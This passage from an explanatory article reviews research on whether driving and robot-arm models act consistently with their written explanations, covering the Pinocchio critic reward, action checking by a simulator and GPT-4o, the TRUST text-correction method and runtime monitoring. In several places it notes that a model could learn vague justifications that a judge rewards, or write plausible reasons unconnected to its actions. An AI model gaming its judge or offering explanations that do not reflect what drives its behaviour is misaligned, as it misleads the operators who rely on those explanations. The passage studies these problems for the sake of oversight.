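- the driving model's own output
- records in which they had swapped one part with the same part of another drive
- records in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had rewritten one part to create a subtle contradiction

Gemini then labeled every pair in every example as consistent or inconsistent.

The critic's reward is the sum of the logarithms of its five probabilities, so one bad step can outweigh four good ones. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is −0.53, but if one drops to 0.01, the sum falls to −5.03. A separate reward, weighted equally, subtracts one point for each meter of average path error, so that drop lowers the total reward as much as an extra 4.5 meters of average error would.

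The researchers trained the driving model on about 100,000 American scenes and tested it on about 20,000 German ones. They compared Pinocchio with a reward for path accuracy alone and with a judge, modeled on Alpamayo's, that grades the text against a reference. The percentages are the share of pairs that Gemini found consistent.

| Check | Imitation only | Path accuracy | Judge with reference | Pinocchio |
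|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description fits image | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Justification fits image | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Decision fits justification | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Path fits decision | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Path fits justification | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Average path error | 6.12 m | 4.17 m | 4.28 m | 4.32 m |

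Pinocchio produced the most consistent answers overall, and its path error was only about 4% higher than with training on path accuracy alone. Its advantage came from the two checks that involve the path. Results were similar on American roads, where 64.8% of its answers passed all five checks, compared with 62.4% for the judge and 47.4% for path accuracy. On German roads, almost four in ten of its answers still contained at least one inconsistency.

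Training that rewarded only path accuracy still raised overall consistency by almost 16 points. Much of that gain came from paths that fitted the text better, so consistency can rise simply because the driving improves.

In the researchers' theory, the second check compares the justification with the scene description, but they instructed Gemini to compare it with the camera image and ignore the description. A model could therefore pass even if its justification had nothing to do with the description.

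### Errors in the judge

Pinocchio can be wrong because Gemini mislabeled its training examples or because Pinocchio learned the labels imperfectly. Four people labeled 100 examples. Excluding ties, Gemini agreed with the majority on 87% to 95% of them, depending on the check. Pinocchio matched Gemini's labels on new examples about 87% of the time, with consistent and inconsistent cases weighted equally.

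These errors seem to have affected the driving model. Pinocchio was least accurate on the first two checks, and those are the checks where the model trained with it did clearly worse than the model trained with the other judge. The other judge also had a reference text to compare with, which may explain some of the difference.

A more serious problem is that Gemini both labeled Pinocchio's training data and scored the final results. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of vague justification, Pinocchio could learn to reward it, and Gemini would then score it as a success. This could explain the small lead of 3.9 points over the other judge. It is less likely to explain the 18-point lead over path accuracy, especially since the other judge, which wasn't trained on Gemini's labels, also produced a large gain.

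### Does the trained model use its text?

Even with higher consistency, the model may still write reasons to suit a path it would have planned anyway. Foutter and colleagues tested the trained model by changing the image but not the text, so their tests can't show whether it relies on what it writes.

The researchers tried two rewards aimed more directly at this reliance. The first was higher when the model's own reasoning made it more confident in its planned path than the image alone did. The resulting model was consistent in 25.0% of cases, slightly worse than before reinforcement learning. The second reward compared the model's confidence after its own reasoning with its confidence after reasoning for a different maneuver. The model trained with this reward was consistent in 43.9% of cases, about the same as when trained on path accuracy alone.

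These rewards may still have made the models depend more on their text. Gemini's scores might not show this, because they measured whether the text made sense with the path, and a model can depend on text in ways that make no sense to a reader. ORION, for example, slowed down in response to a meaningless repeated word. Rewarding dependence alone could encourage more of this, and rewarding consistency alone could encourage plausible explanations that don't affect the path, so a useful reward would probably have to combine the two.

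The researchers' test with inserted hazards gives some indirect evidence. Gemini added a danger, such as a fire, a wrong-way vehicle or a fallen cyclist, to the camera image in 66 German scenes. It then scored whether the text recognized the danger, whether the path changed sensibly, and whether the text and the path were consistent.

The Pinocchio-trained model passed the text check in 18.2% of scenes, the path check in 31.8%, and the combined check in only 7.6%. Alpamayo 1.5 passed the combined check in 4.6%. The reported 1.6-fold improvement is the difference between five scenes and three, which could easily be chance.

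The separate scores are more informative, corresponding to 21 scenes with a proper change of path and 12 with proper recognition in the text. In at least nine scenes, the car responded to a danger that its text omitted or described badly, so something other than an accurate written account of the hazard must have changed its path. None of the models had trained on AI-generated images, so they might do better with real hazards, but operators would most want the explanation to be right when the danger is rare.

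### Choosing an action that fits the text

Wu and colleagues check a robot arm's actions before it carries them out, without changing the model that controls it. The model writes a short plan, such as "pick up the soup," and generates ten possible sequences of movements. A simulator runs each sequence up to the point where the model would write its next step. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, then uses images of the outcome to judge whether it fulfills the plan. The arm carries out the first sequence that passes.

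When the model was trained on the largest of three datasets, the check raised success from 89% to 97% on familiar tasks, from 38% to 53% on new combinations of familiar steps, and from 25% to 45% with an unfamiliar background and camera angle. With the smallest dataset, the check didn't help with new combinations (16% with it, 18% without). The method can only choose among the model's own proposals, and a poorly trained model may not propose anything that works.

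This approach avoids the main problem with training because the model isn't rewarded for writing a plan that is easy to satisfy. It also makes the robot's movements depend on the meaning of the plan. If the plan is to pick up the soup, the check should reject a movement that picks up the cream cheese, even if the model generated that movement without following the plan. But the check covers only what the arm is supposed to achieve, not whether the plan is good or why the model wrote it.

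A real robot would probably improve less than reported. Wu and colleagues used copies of the test environment to predict each outcome, then continued from the final state of the successful copy. In effect, the arm could try each step up to ten times and keep an attempt that worked. A real robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and either could wrongly predict that a bowl won't slip. GPT-4o also made mistakes when objects hid one another or when it had to judge whether the gripper was touching something.

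Going from one candidate to ten increased the average computing time from 147 to 347 milliseconds per movement step. Each GPT-4o query took 7 to 10 seconds, though it ran in the background while the other candidates were still developing. A pause of several seconds may be acceptable before an arm picks up a can, but a car approaching a cyclist doesn't have that long.

### Correcting the text as the model writes it

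Karnik and colleagues correct the text before the model chooses an action. Their method, TRUST, uses a separate network that looks at the camera images and the unfinished text and estimates the probability that the complete text will be correct. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the software takes the ten most likely next tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adjusts their probabilities:

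new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × [token's score − average score])

Each token's score is the logarithm of the odds that the text will turn out correct if the model writes that token next. For driving, the researchers set β, the strength of the correction, to 15. At that setting, the correction makes a token that scores 0.1 above the average about 4.5 times as likely as before, relative to an average token.

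To train the network, the researchers generated six texts per scene and kept the scenes where the texts contradicted one another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 judged a text correct if the images supported its claims and the behavior it proposed was suitable. On new scenes, TRUST raised the share of correct texts by Alpamayo 1.5 from 75.9% to 90.0%. It corrected 76.1% of the wrong texts and made 5.6% of the correct ones wrong. In one scene, the original text proposed nudging around a stopped vehicle that didn't exist, and TRUST changed it to propose stopping for a real stop sign.

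The improvement also appeared when a second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed 100 scenes (from 67.8% to 79.5%), so it doesn't depend entirely on one judge.

Karnik and colleagues then let the model drive through 888 simulated scenes based on real recordings. In the 300 hardest, collisions fell from 46 (15.33%) to 32 (10.67%). No language model has to judge whether a simulated car has hit something, so this result is much less exposed to the judge's errors. The driving model was unchanged and only its text differed, so the text must have affected the driving. Statements about braking more than doubled, and the total slowing that followed them nearly tripled, which suggests that the car was responding to what the text meant.

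The results on the hard scenes call for some caution because the researchers chose scenes in which the uncorrected model had strayed more than 30 meters from the recorded path. Part of a bad run may be bad luck, so almost any other version would probably do better on the same scenes. The study also tested a version in which the model wrote four complete texts and acted on the one that TRUST's network rated highest. That version had the same advantage, and its path error fell too, but it still had 46 collisions. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop to 32 collisions.

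Across all 888 scenes, the collision rate fell only from 16.22% to 15.32%, which was not statistically significant. The published percentages imply that collisions in the 588 easier scenes rose from 98 to 104. Close encounters in the hard scenes also rose, from 5% to 6%, though the combined rate of collisions and close encounters still fell significantly. If these small increases are real, correcting the text only in hard scenes might be better.

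Computing time is a bigger obstacle. TRUST increases Alpamayo 1.5's by about 81%, to 2.27 seconds per decision on a powerful data-center processor. A car at 48 km/h travels about 30 meters in that time.

Software can also monitor a model without correcting it. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies how to check during a drive whether Alpamayo 1.5's path is consistent with its text. Its test set has 150 pairs of texts and paths, and annotators judged the reliability of each text without using the path. Judging the text separately helps distinguish a car that follows a false sentence from one that ignores a true sentence, and these two problems need different remedies.

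TRUST also improved the text of the robot-arm model DeepThinkVLA. The share of correct statements about whether the arm was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct choices of the next action rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. But over 1,509 attempts, the arm's success rate went from 78.86% to 78.26%. The corrections turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

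An operator watching this arm would get a more accurate account of what it was holding. The gripper's movements also matched the stated intention in 14.0% of cases, up from 9.0%, although the fingers moved about as often as before. Since the arm was no more successful, the most likely reason is that the text described more accurately the movements the arm would have made anyway.
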